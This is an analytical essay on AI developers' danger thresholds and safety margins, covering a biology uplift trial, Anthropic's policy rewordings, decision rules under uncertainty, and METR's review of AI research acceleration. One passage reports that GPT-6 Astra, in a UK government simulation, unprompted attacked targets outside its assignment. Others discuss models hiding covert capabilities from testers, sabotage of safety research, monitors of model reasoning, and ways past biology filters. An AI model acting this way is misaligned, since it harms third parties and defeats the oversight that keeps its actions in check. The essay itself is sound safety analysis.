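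Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks, which was the trial's main outcome. With so few successes, the difference means very little. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rate they saw without AI, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

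Other results suggested a modest benefit from AI. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

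*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* mentions doubling the chance of a successful attack as one possible trigger for biology. If the uncertainty in the trial's estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a one-in-eight chance that AI more than doubled success at a typical task. A developer could reasonably cite the trial as evidence against a tenfold effect on novices like these, but not as proof that the effect was less than twofold.

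The trial also shows that a test score can be a poor measure of danger. GPT-5, which participants could use for the last two weeks, scored about 41 percent on a virology test on which experts averaged about 22 percent. Anyone who set the danger threshold at the experts' score would have concluded that novices with such a model were already dangerous. But in the laboratory, the models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use for one of the tasks, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. An expert might have noticed the mistakes, but Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question.

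The trial doesn't give an upper bound on the danger, and Hong and colleagues warn against using its results as a worst-case estimate. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, and no participant could study the tasks outside the sessions. A determined attacker would try harder. But the trial may also overstate the danger, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

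AI models have also improved since the trial. By April 2026 the best score on the virology test was about 52 percent, and the trial doesn't show how much those extra points help a novice. It also didn't include experts. In its own trials, Anthropic scored the written protocols that participants produced and found an uplift of 1.82 times with one model and 1.97 times with a later one. Both are just below a trigger of 2, but Anthropic reported them without confidence intervals, so the true figures could easily be above it.

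### A threshold for the pace of AI research

If AI systems took over AI research, every other danger could arrive sooner. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a threshold for this risk based on the speed of AI progress. A company would cross it if its models improved at least five times as fast as an earlier trend for at least three months. The paper doesn't try to estimate the harm from automated AI research, because nothing like it has happened before.

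The paper measures improvement on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. In the baseline period, Anthropic's best models gained about 16 points a year, so the threshold would be about 82 points a year, about five times that rate. From November 2025 to April 2026 they gained 16 points in 134 days, a rate of 44 points a year, or 2.7 times the baseline. The baseline has to stay fixed because if it rose with each new model, a company could accelerate steadily for years without appearing to break the trend.

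The fivefold figure comes from OpenAI's policy. The paper argues that it is equivalent to the doubling for a year in Anthropic's policy. Five times the normal pace for three months and twice the normal pace for 12 months both give 12 months of extra progress. But the proposed rule counts only the pace. A company working at four times the normal pace for a year would gain three extra years of progress without crossing the threshold. A limit on total extra progress would avoid this.

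The measurement also comes late, because a model's score reflects research the company did before it had that model to help. The threshold is a floor that fits the policies of three companies, not an estimate of how fast progress has to be before it becomes dangerous. It can serve as a trigger level, but nobody knows whether it is above or below the danger threshold, or by how much.

### Actors, defences and access

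The danger threshold depends on the attacker because the AI system only has to supply what the attacker lacks. A novice needs help with nearly everything, a team of biologists may need help with one step, and a state that already has the skills may gain little. A developer that states a single threshold is therefore assuming a particular kind of attacker, even if it doesn't specify which.

The threshold also depends on defences. In the earlier example with public access and a $500 billion baseline, better security that halved the success rate of real attacks would raise the threshold from 3.3 to 6.7 percent. A free tool that doubled the success rate would lower it to 1.7 percent. Neither change involves the AI system, so the developer could repeat all its tests, get identical scores and still have a different margin.

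A calculation may also assume a defence that isn't there. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that the company's filters against help with biological weapons did not cover contractors' conversations for eleven months. That doesn't mean any contractor misused a model, but an estimate that applied the multiplier for filtered access to all of Anthropic's users would have understated the exposure during that period.

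### How Anthropic reworded its thresholds

Company policies define trigger levels in words, and these definitions can also change. In 2026 Anthropic reworded two of its most important ones.

The first concerns new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In April, Anthropic's policy set the threshold at models that could "significantly help" teams with some resources and expertise to make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anthropic conceded that month that many models already gave significant help if the phrase was read literally. It argued that the literal reading didn't match the risks the policy was meant to address, and said it would probably change the text. Anthropic (2026) revised it in May, saying it aimed to track "the threat model of concern" better.

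Under the policy Anthropic adopted in July, a model crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it to do work, from design to deployment, that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. Replacing a specialist is a higher bar than giving significant help. But the policy now covers weapons with effects comparable to COVID-19, which is a lower bar than effects "far beyond" it. The policy also gives an example of a baseline for comparison, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline like this prevents a company from calling each model harmless because the previous one was nearly as capable.

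The second threshold concerns automated AI research. In February, it referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Some readers weren't sure whether this meant twice as much progress in AI capabilities or researchers who were twice as productive. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in capabilities. Doubling researchers' productivity may not double that progress, because they may still have to wait for computing power.

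After the April change, the threshold was double the rate of progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. The July policy requires the rate to be double both that and the fastest rate Anthropic has seen over an extended period without such help. If the expected rate is 15 points a year and the fastest past rate was 20, the threshold rises from 30 points a year to 40. The July policy also changes the test of whether continued progress "could" cause further acceleration to whether it "seems likely to" do so. Both changes make the threshold harder to cross. A model also crosses the threshold if it could fully replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

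METR (2026) had already objected to how Anthropic used the earlier wording. It reviewed the AI research section of the company's February risk report and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. A survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR also thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. The doubling test addresses part of this concern, but a company progressing at 1.8 times the normal rate would stay below the threshold and still make about a year and a half of extra progress in two years.

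Other critics object to what the policy leaves out. Its February rewrite dropped cyberattacks as a category, although earlier versions had said they could pose serious risks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) calls it odd to exclude cyber risks from the core threats, even if one thinks they aren't catastrophic enough on their own. The policy also no longer specifies in advance which test results would count as crossing a threshold. Anthropic says it can't give such details because AI is developing too quickly. But a company that decides what a result means after seeing it can more easily convince itself of the answer it wants, which is a main reason for setting thresholds in advance.

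The wording may soon matter in practice. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic saw signs in August that its models were getting better at automated research.

Some of the revisions corrected real faults, and a company shouldn't keep a threshold it knows is badly worded. But raising a trigger level makes the margin look wider without making anybody safer, and companies are most tempted to do it when a model is about to cross the threshold. Anthropic could address this concern by judging each new model against both the old and new wording for a year and publishing both results. If the results differ, outsiders can ask what new evidence about the danger justifies the change.

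### Setting the trigger low on purpose

If nobody knows where the danger threshold is, a company can set its trigger level well below the lowest plausible value. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends margins wide enough to cover uncertainty in both the risk estimates and the safeguards. It argues for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety while data are scarce. A company that compares its models with human experts would therefore act well before a model matches them.

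The company worried about its water utility set its danger threshold at 50 percent, the average score of cybersecurity apprentices. It might now admit that the true threshold could be 15 points lower and that its tests could understate the model's ability by 6 points. If new models also gain 10 points in the time it takes to install safeguards, the trigger should be at 50 − 15 − 6 − 10 = 19 percent. That is only 7 points above the 12 percent scored by non-experts who had a search engine but no AI.

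A trigger that low will produce false alarms. GPT-4o scored about 30 percent on the virology test in 2024, above the experts' 22 percent. A company with a trigger below the experts' score would have had to add safeguards a year before the laboratory trial found, at most, a modest benefit for novices. If almost every model crosses the trigger, it no longer distinguishes dangerous models from the rest, and the company will come under pressure to raise it.

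Whether the false alarms are worth it depends on the costs. Suppose the safeguards cost $20 million and would prevent $10 billion in expected harm if the model is dangerous. Installing them is then worthwhile once the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 0.2 percent. Those figures make a low trigger easy to defend, but it is harder to defend if the required response is to withdraw a product that doctors and engineers use every day.

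Companies can reduce the conflict by using several trigger levels. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes how other industries require stricter measures as risk rises, and Anthropic's July policy says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards. At 19 percent, the company might only have to pay for a realistic trial with non-experts on a copy of the utility's network. That would cost far less than withdrawing the model, and the results would help show whether 50 percent was the right threshold.

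## Deciding what to do when a margin can no longer be shown

Suppose the company worried about its water utility pays for the realistic trial. Twenty non-experts attack a copy of the utility's network with the AI system's help, and one gets in. The company regards a 10 percent success rate as the danger threshold. One success in 20 attempts gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.1 to 25 percent, so the company can't show whether the system is above or below the threshold.

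The company's next step depends on who has the burden of proof. If others have to show that the system is dangerous, the company can release it. If the company has to show that the system is safe, as Buhl and colleagues think developers should, it can't do so, because the upper end of the interval is well above 10 percent.

"We cannot rule it out" is a weak statement by itself. A company that had run no trial could say it truthfully, and so could a company whose non-experts got in three times out of 20. Before deciding what to do, a company needs at least a rough idea of how likely the system is to be over the threshold.

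### When safeguards are worth their cost

Let p be the chance that the system is over the danger threshold, B the harm that safeguards would avert if it is, and C the cost of the safeguards. They are worth adding when

p × B > C,

which means that p has to exceed C/B. If the safeguards would avert $10 billion of harm and cost $50 million, p only has to exceed 0.5 percent.

After the trial, p is probably far above that. If the company began by treating every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, one success in 20 leaves a 36 percent chance that the true rate exceeds 10 percent. A colleague who started out more optimistic might put that chance at 5 percent. They don't have to settle the disagreement, because either figure is far more than enough to justify the safeguards.

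They do have to settle it if the response is expensive. Suppose that withdrawing the system would avert the same $10 billion but cost its users $2 billion. Withdrawal is then worthwhile only if p exceeds 20 percent, and the two colleagues reach opposite conclusions. So a company that can't show a margin has enough reason to take cheap precautions, but it needs some evidence that the danger is real before taking expensive ones.

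The rule also depends on what other companies do, because it counts only the harm that the safeguards would prevent. If attackers could switch to a rival's unprotected model, that harm might fall from $10 billion to $500 million, and p would have to exceed 10 percent. Another problem is that the company pays for the safeguards while other people bear most of the risk. A company that expected to suffer 1 percent of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, would count only $100 million and wait until p reached 50 percent.

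If the feared outcome is human extinction, nobody agrees on a value for B, and a large enough value makes any precaution worthwhile at any p. The rule then can't separate sensible precautions from absurd ones. A cap on the probability of disaster, like the one in ten million a year in Buhl and colleagues' illustrative safety case, may be more useful there.

A system may still be unsafe to release after the company has added every safeguard that was worth its cost. Suppose a system over the threshold would do $12 billion of harm without safeguards and $2 billion with them. If there is a 36 percent chance that the system is over the threshold, the expected harm with safeguards is still $720 million, and somebody has to decide whether the system's benefits justify it. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 requires regular Risk Reports that explain whether the benefits of its models justify the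 risks.

### Precaution without proof

In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, without establishing that the model needed them. It took this step, which it called precautionary and provisional, because it couldn't clearly rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. The safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), included filters on users' questions and the model's answers, and stronger protection against theft of the weights. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, as saying its modelling suggested that using the model to make something like COVID "might be possible".

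Anthropic still used an inability argument for the next level up, saying it had ruled out that Claude Opus 4 needed the stricter ASL-4 safeguards. Obsolete pointed out that in 2023 the company had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, including tests that would give warning of it. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the current one did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. This reply did not address the missing warning tests, without which outsiders had little to check the claim about Opus 4 against.

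Two months later OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out long tasks for its user. OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability in biology was the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reports that the company had no definitive evidence that the system could do this but decided to treat it as High.

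The test results were mixed. ChatGPT agent answered four of ten questions correctly on a hard biology test, compared with 1.5 for an earlier model, o3. That result is compatible with a true score anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent, so the test could hardly show whether the model had reached the trigger level. In a test on acquiring pathogens, it got past an error that had commonly stopped earlier models. On other tests it did about as well as o3. Experts saw substantial potential for uplift, particularly for people with laboratory experience, but the trigger level was about novices.

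OpenAI scrutinized all prompts about biology more closely before the system could answer, which cost far less than withholding the product. But a week earlier xAI had released Grok 4 without any safety information, and testers found that it would give detailed instructions for making two nerve agents. A competitor's model could therefore still enable some of the harm that OpenAI's safeguards might have averted.

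Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) report in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview crossed Google's "early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks. A company that sets an alert like this well below its trigger level can prepare safeguards while it can still show a margin.

In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). On August 7 it said that it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached "Critical", the level above High and the highest in its policy. OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On September 1 OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity, according to its *Path to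 Astra* (2026).

OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after that. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Doubts about biology have lasted much longer, perhaps partly because testers can stage a cyberattack on a practice network in days, while a laboratory trial takes months.

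A later test showed how much now depends on the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute ran a pre-release version of Astra in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, Astra, unprompted, attacked targets outside its assignment through their software suppliers. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 percent (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026).

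### Safeguards and the inability claims inside them

A company that no longer claims its model is too weak to be dangerous has to argue that people can't get at the dangerous abilities and that the model won't use them on its own. *ai companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* reports that four companies say their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, and that they point to safeguards against misuse and theft. It calls the evidence from OpenAI and especially Anthropic decent, though short of a full safety case. It also warns that stopping misuse and ordinary hackers is much easier than preventing harm from misaligned models and keeping states from stealing the weights, which companies will have to do later.

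Anthropic's February policy sets out what developers should be able to argue at each level. For known kinds of biological weapon, a developer should argue that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the product or steal the weights. For AI systems that can automate AI research, the argument also has to cover teams backed by the strongest states and the developer's own insiders, including the chief executive. These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

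An argument like this still contains an inability claim, but the claim is now that attackers can't get past the filters. The developer's evidence is that a red team tried and mostly failed, so all the earlier questions about failed tests apply here too, including whether the red team is as good as the attackers.

Anthropic has tried to answer that last question by experiment. It built an automated system to search for ways past its biological-weapons filters and compared it with its bug bounties run between April 20 and September 11, 2026, which paid outsiders for finding such weaknesses. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that on October 6, almost three months early, Anthropic met its goal of matching or exceeding what all the bounty participants could find together. This is good evidence about attackers who resemble those participants, but weaker evidence about a state with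 a large team of specialists.

Developers can also still use claims about what the model can't do. The February policy discusses the danger that AI systems used inside a company could sabotage its safety research or the training of later models. While that danger is merely plausible, the policy allows a simple argument that relies heavily on the systems' limited abilities. Later, the developer must add monitoring, restrictions and evidence that the systems aren't inclined to deceive. Even then, the policy's list of likely evidence includes tests showing that the systems can't carry out irreversible sabotage, which generally means sabotage that nobody notices.

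Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims about misalignment, the first of which is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. thezvi notes that Anthropic acknowledges many of the other claims would fail if this one were false. So the safeguards, including any monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, depend on a claim about what the models can't do. That claim is especially hard to test because a model with strong covert capabilities might be able to hide them from the testers.

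### The 85 percent mark

The August report also contains perhaps the most detailed margin claim an AI developer has published. It concerns automated AI research and covers both ways of crossing Anthropic's threshold, which are replacing its research staff and doubling the pace of progress.

To judge whether a model could replace the staff, Anthropic used a test called CoBench. It consists of problems from the company's own research that somebody has already solved, and the model has to find the underlying cause of each. Anthropic left out problems that its model Claude Mythos Preview could already solve reliably. According to thezvi's account, the company thinks that a score of 85 percent would represent a model able to replace its research staff. thezvi gives these scores:

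| Model | CoBench score | Points below 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 54.8% | 30.2 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 50.3% | 34.7 |
| Model 2 | 62.8% | 22.2 |

Model 2 is an internal model that Anthropic doesn't plan to release, as Axios reported.

thezvi doesn't explain how Anthropic arrived at 85 percent. One possible justification is that people had solved all of the problems, so a model that could replace the staff should solve nearly all of them, with some allowance for badly posed ones. That would make 85 a reasonable guess. To test it, Anthropic could check whether earlier gains on CoBench went together with models taking over more of the research.

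The scores also raise doubts about how precise the test is. Claude Mythos 5 scored 4.5 points below the older Claude Mythos Preview, even though Anthropic had removed the problems that the older model found easiest. Either the test is noisy by several points or it measures something other than general research ability.

Even if the mark is right, 22 points may not be far. Model 2 scored 12.5 points more than Claude Mythos 5, and two more gains of that size would bring the score to 87.8. Anthropic had finished training two further models by October. On the company's broad index of capability, however, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. Because the two measures differ so much on how large a step Model 2 was, the 22 points are hard to convert into months.

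Other evidence supports the claim that no model could yet replace the whole staff. thezvi reports that Anthropic considered senior researchers especially hard to replace, although a substantial number of its engineers thought models might fully replace junior employees within several months. A model could pass CoBench and still be poor at choosing what to study. This does not weaken an inability argument, which depends only on the assumption that any model able to replace the staff would pass.

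### A margin of 1.5 percent

The margin was much thinner for the pace of progress. Anthropic said in the August report that leading indicators suggested an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR, which had access to an unredacted version, thought the public one understated the acceleration. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted figures. That is about 1.5 percent below 2, and no known way of measuring AI progress is that precise.

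In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned toward thinking that they had not.

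These judgements are compatible because the doubling is a trigger level, which Anthropic set far below the danger it fears most. In the passage thezvi quotes, the company describes that danger as progress equivalent to a 1,000-fold to 10-billion-fold increase in scale within a year, and calls the doubling a potential early warning. So METR could doubt the margin below the trigger level and still accept that the models were far from catastrophe.

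It's unclear how long that second margin would last, because faster research produces better models, which may speed up research again. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident that it had found every bottleneck.

METR also had to estimate how much of the acceleration came from AI, since the threshold doesn't count a doubling that comes mainly from hiring or computing power. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess was about 80 percent. Staff surveys were harder to use. Employees who used the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, The Indian Express reported, but the pace of progress had only about doubled. Either the employees overestimated the effect or most of the extra work didn't lead to better models.

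METR explains in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. METR's staff don't all draw the same conclusion. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Cotra as saying that her reading of METR's findings and Anthropic's policy is that the company had already crossed the threshold.

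Anthropic then changed its own position within days. Zinner traced the change through the documents that it filed for its stock market listing:

- On October 26 it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred.
- On November 2 it added that this had already happened in the past, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold.
- On November 10 it said that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold".

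Anthropic based this determination on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true because Anthropic's policy allows it to count an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

Relying on forecasts is sensible here because test scores lag behind the research, so a company that waits for them will respond late. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than tests. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it had redacted METR's discussion of such forecasts.

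Under its own policy, Anthropic plans to be logging all critical AI development at this threshold and using AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' alignment. In the November 10 filing, it said that it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised the company would publish its own analysis and further safety steps in the following weeks.

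### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic had already run into the same difficulty with biology. When it announced version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, it wrote that its preset capability levels had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected, leaving it in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results. Such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

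Anthropic's old policy worked roughly as intended within the company, which added safeguards when it couldn't rule out the danger. Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would produce evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act, but this mostly didn't happen. Anthropic says its uncertainty about the danger made a weak case for the rest of the industry to act.

The decision rule helps explain why. Suppose Anthropic puts p at 5 percent. That easily justifies spending $50 million of its money to avert $10 billion of harm. If a government would have to impose $1 billion of costs on the whole industry to avert the same harm, p has to exceed 10 percent, which is higher than Anthropic's estimate. A rival might look at the same tests and put p at 0.1 percent. Anthropic can act on its own estimate, but it can't make anyone else accept it, and a sceptic has no reason to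 accept it on the strength of "we were unable to rule it out".

Precaution may remove some of the evidence that would persuade others, because if the safeguards work, nobody sees what the model would have done without them.

Anthropic also said it changed the policy because governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and because a single company might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the strictest of RAND's security standards for model weights is not currently possible to meet and would probably require help from national security agencies.

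Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for everyone. The company argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is the earlier problem of a rival's unprotected model, which reduces the harm that one company's safeguards can avert. The argument is reasonable, but every developer can use it, and if they all do, nobody adopts the stricter safeguards. Anthropic responds with commitments that take effect when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

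thezvi objects that companies should honour a threshold even when they think that a particular case shouldn't count, because that is what a commitment is for. He would allow a company to relax a rule on good evidence, but he wants the bar to be much higher than it is now, especially when a model is about to cross the threshold.

### Objections to safety cases written by developers

Newman and colleagues argue that private companies must not decide alone what is safe enough, because everybody bears the risk. They want government, academia and civil society to help set and oversee the thresholds. The companies' existing policies give this view some support. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8 percent,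 and the median was 18 percent. Those industries had decades to develop their methods, which is a fair defence of the low scores but also a reason to trust the companies' own judgement less.

Anthropic largely accepts the objection. In its February policy, it says the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is adequate. Until such bodies exist, Anthropic can invite reviewers, but on its own terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. However, their review was fairly brief and based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust,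 which helps oversee the company, can demand an outside audit of the Risk Reports, but The Next Web noted that it had not asked for one in August.

METR had far more access for its November assessment, but Anthropic redacted far more of the result. McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and would increase the danger by showing other developers how to go faster. That is a good reason to keep the details from competitors, but not from a regulator with a legal duty of confidentiality, who could read the whole report and decide whether the conclusion follows.

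Another objection is that a safety case encourages advocacy, because its writers start from the conclusion that the system is safe and look for evidence to support it. thezvi thinks this happened in the August report. At several points, he writes, Anthropic concedes a version of his objection but leaves its conclusion unchanged. He also criticises its argument about misalignment, which works through eight specific ways a model could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic chose the list and planned its defences around it, so good defences against those eight are weak evidence of protection against a ninth that nobody thought of. He had expected stronger arguments, and he finished the report slightly less confident that the risk was low.

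Defenders of safety cases can answer that thezvi was able to make these criticisms only because Anthropic had written its argument down. METR could also recalculate the acceleration from figures in the private version. A company that announced only "the risk is low" would have given its critics nothing specific to check. This reply is strong if the critics are independent and somebody has to answer them, but much weaker if the developer chooses them. Anthropic included Claude's own review of the misalignment assessment, in which Claude did raise a concern about the alignment tests. But the assessment was about whether Claude models can be trusted, so Claude's approval would have been weak evidence.

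Finally, if companies announce for one model after another that they can't rule out a disaster, and no disaster follows, people may stop heeding the warnings. But the absence of a disaster would be weak evidence that the warnings were unjustified. If each of ten releases carried a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, there would still be about a 90 percent chance that none of them caused one. Effective safeguards would make a catastrophe even less likely.

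False alarms are still a real danger, and companies can reduce it by saying more precisely what they mean. OpenAI used different words for Astra when it suspected the Critical level and when it made the designation, so outsiders could see that its judgement had changed. A company could also publish its estimate of p, along with the test results that would lead it to raise the estimate or lift the safeguards. Readers could then tell a 1 percent suspicion from a 40 percent one. According to The Next Web, Anthropic loosened its biology safeguards on one public model in 2026. If it had stated beforehand what evidence would justify that, outsiders could judge whether it had the evidence or had just grown tired of the precaution.
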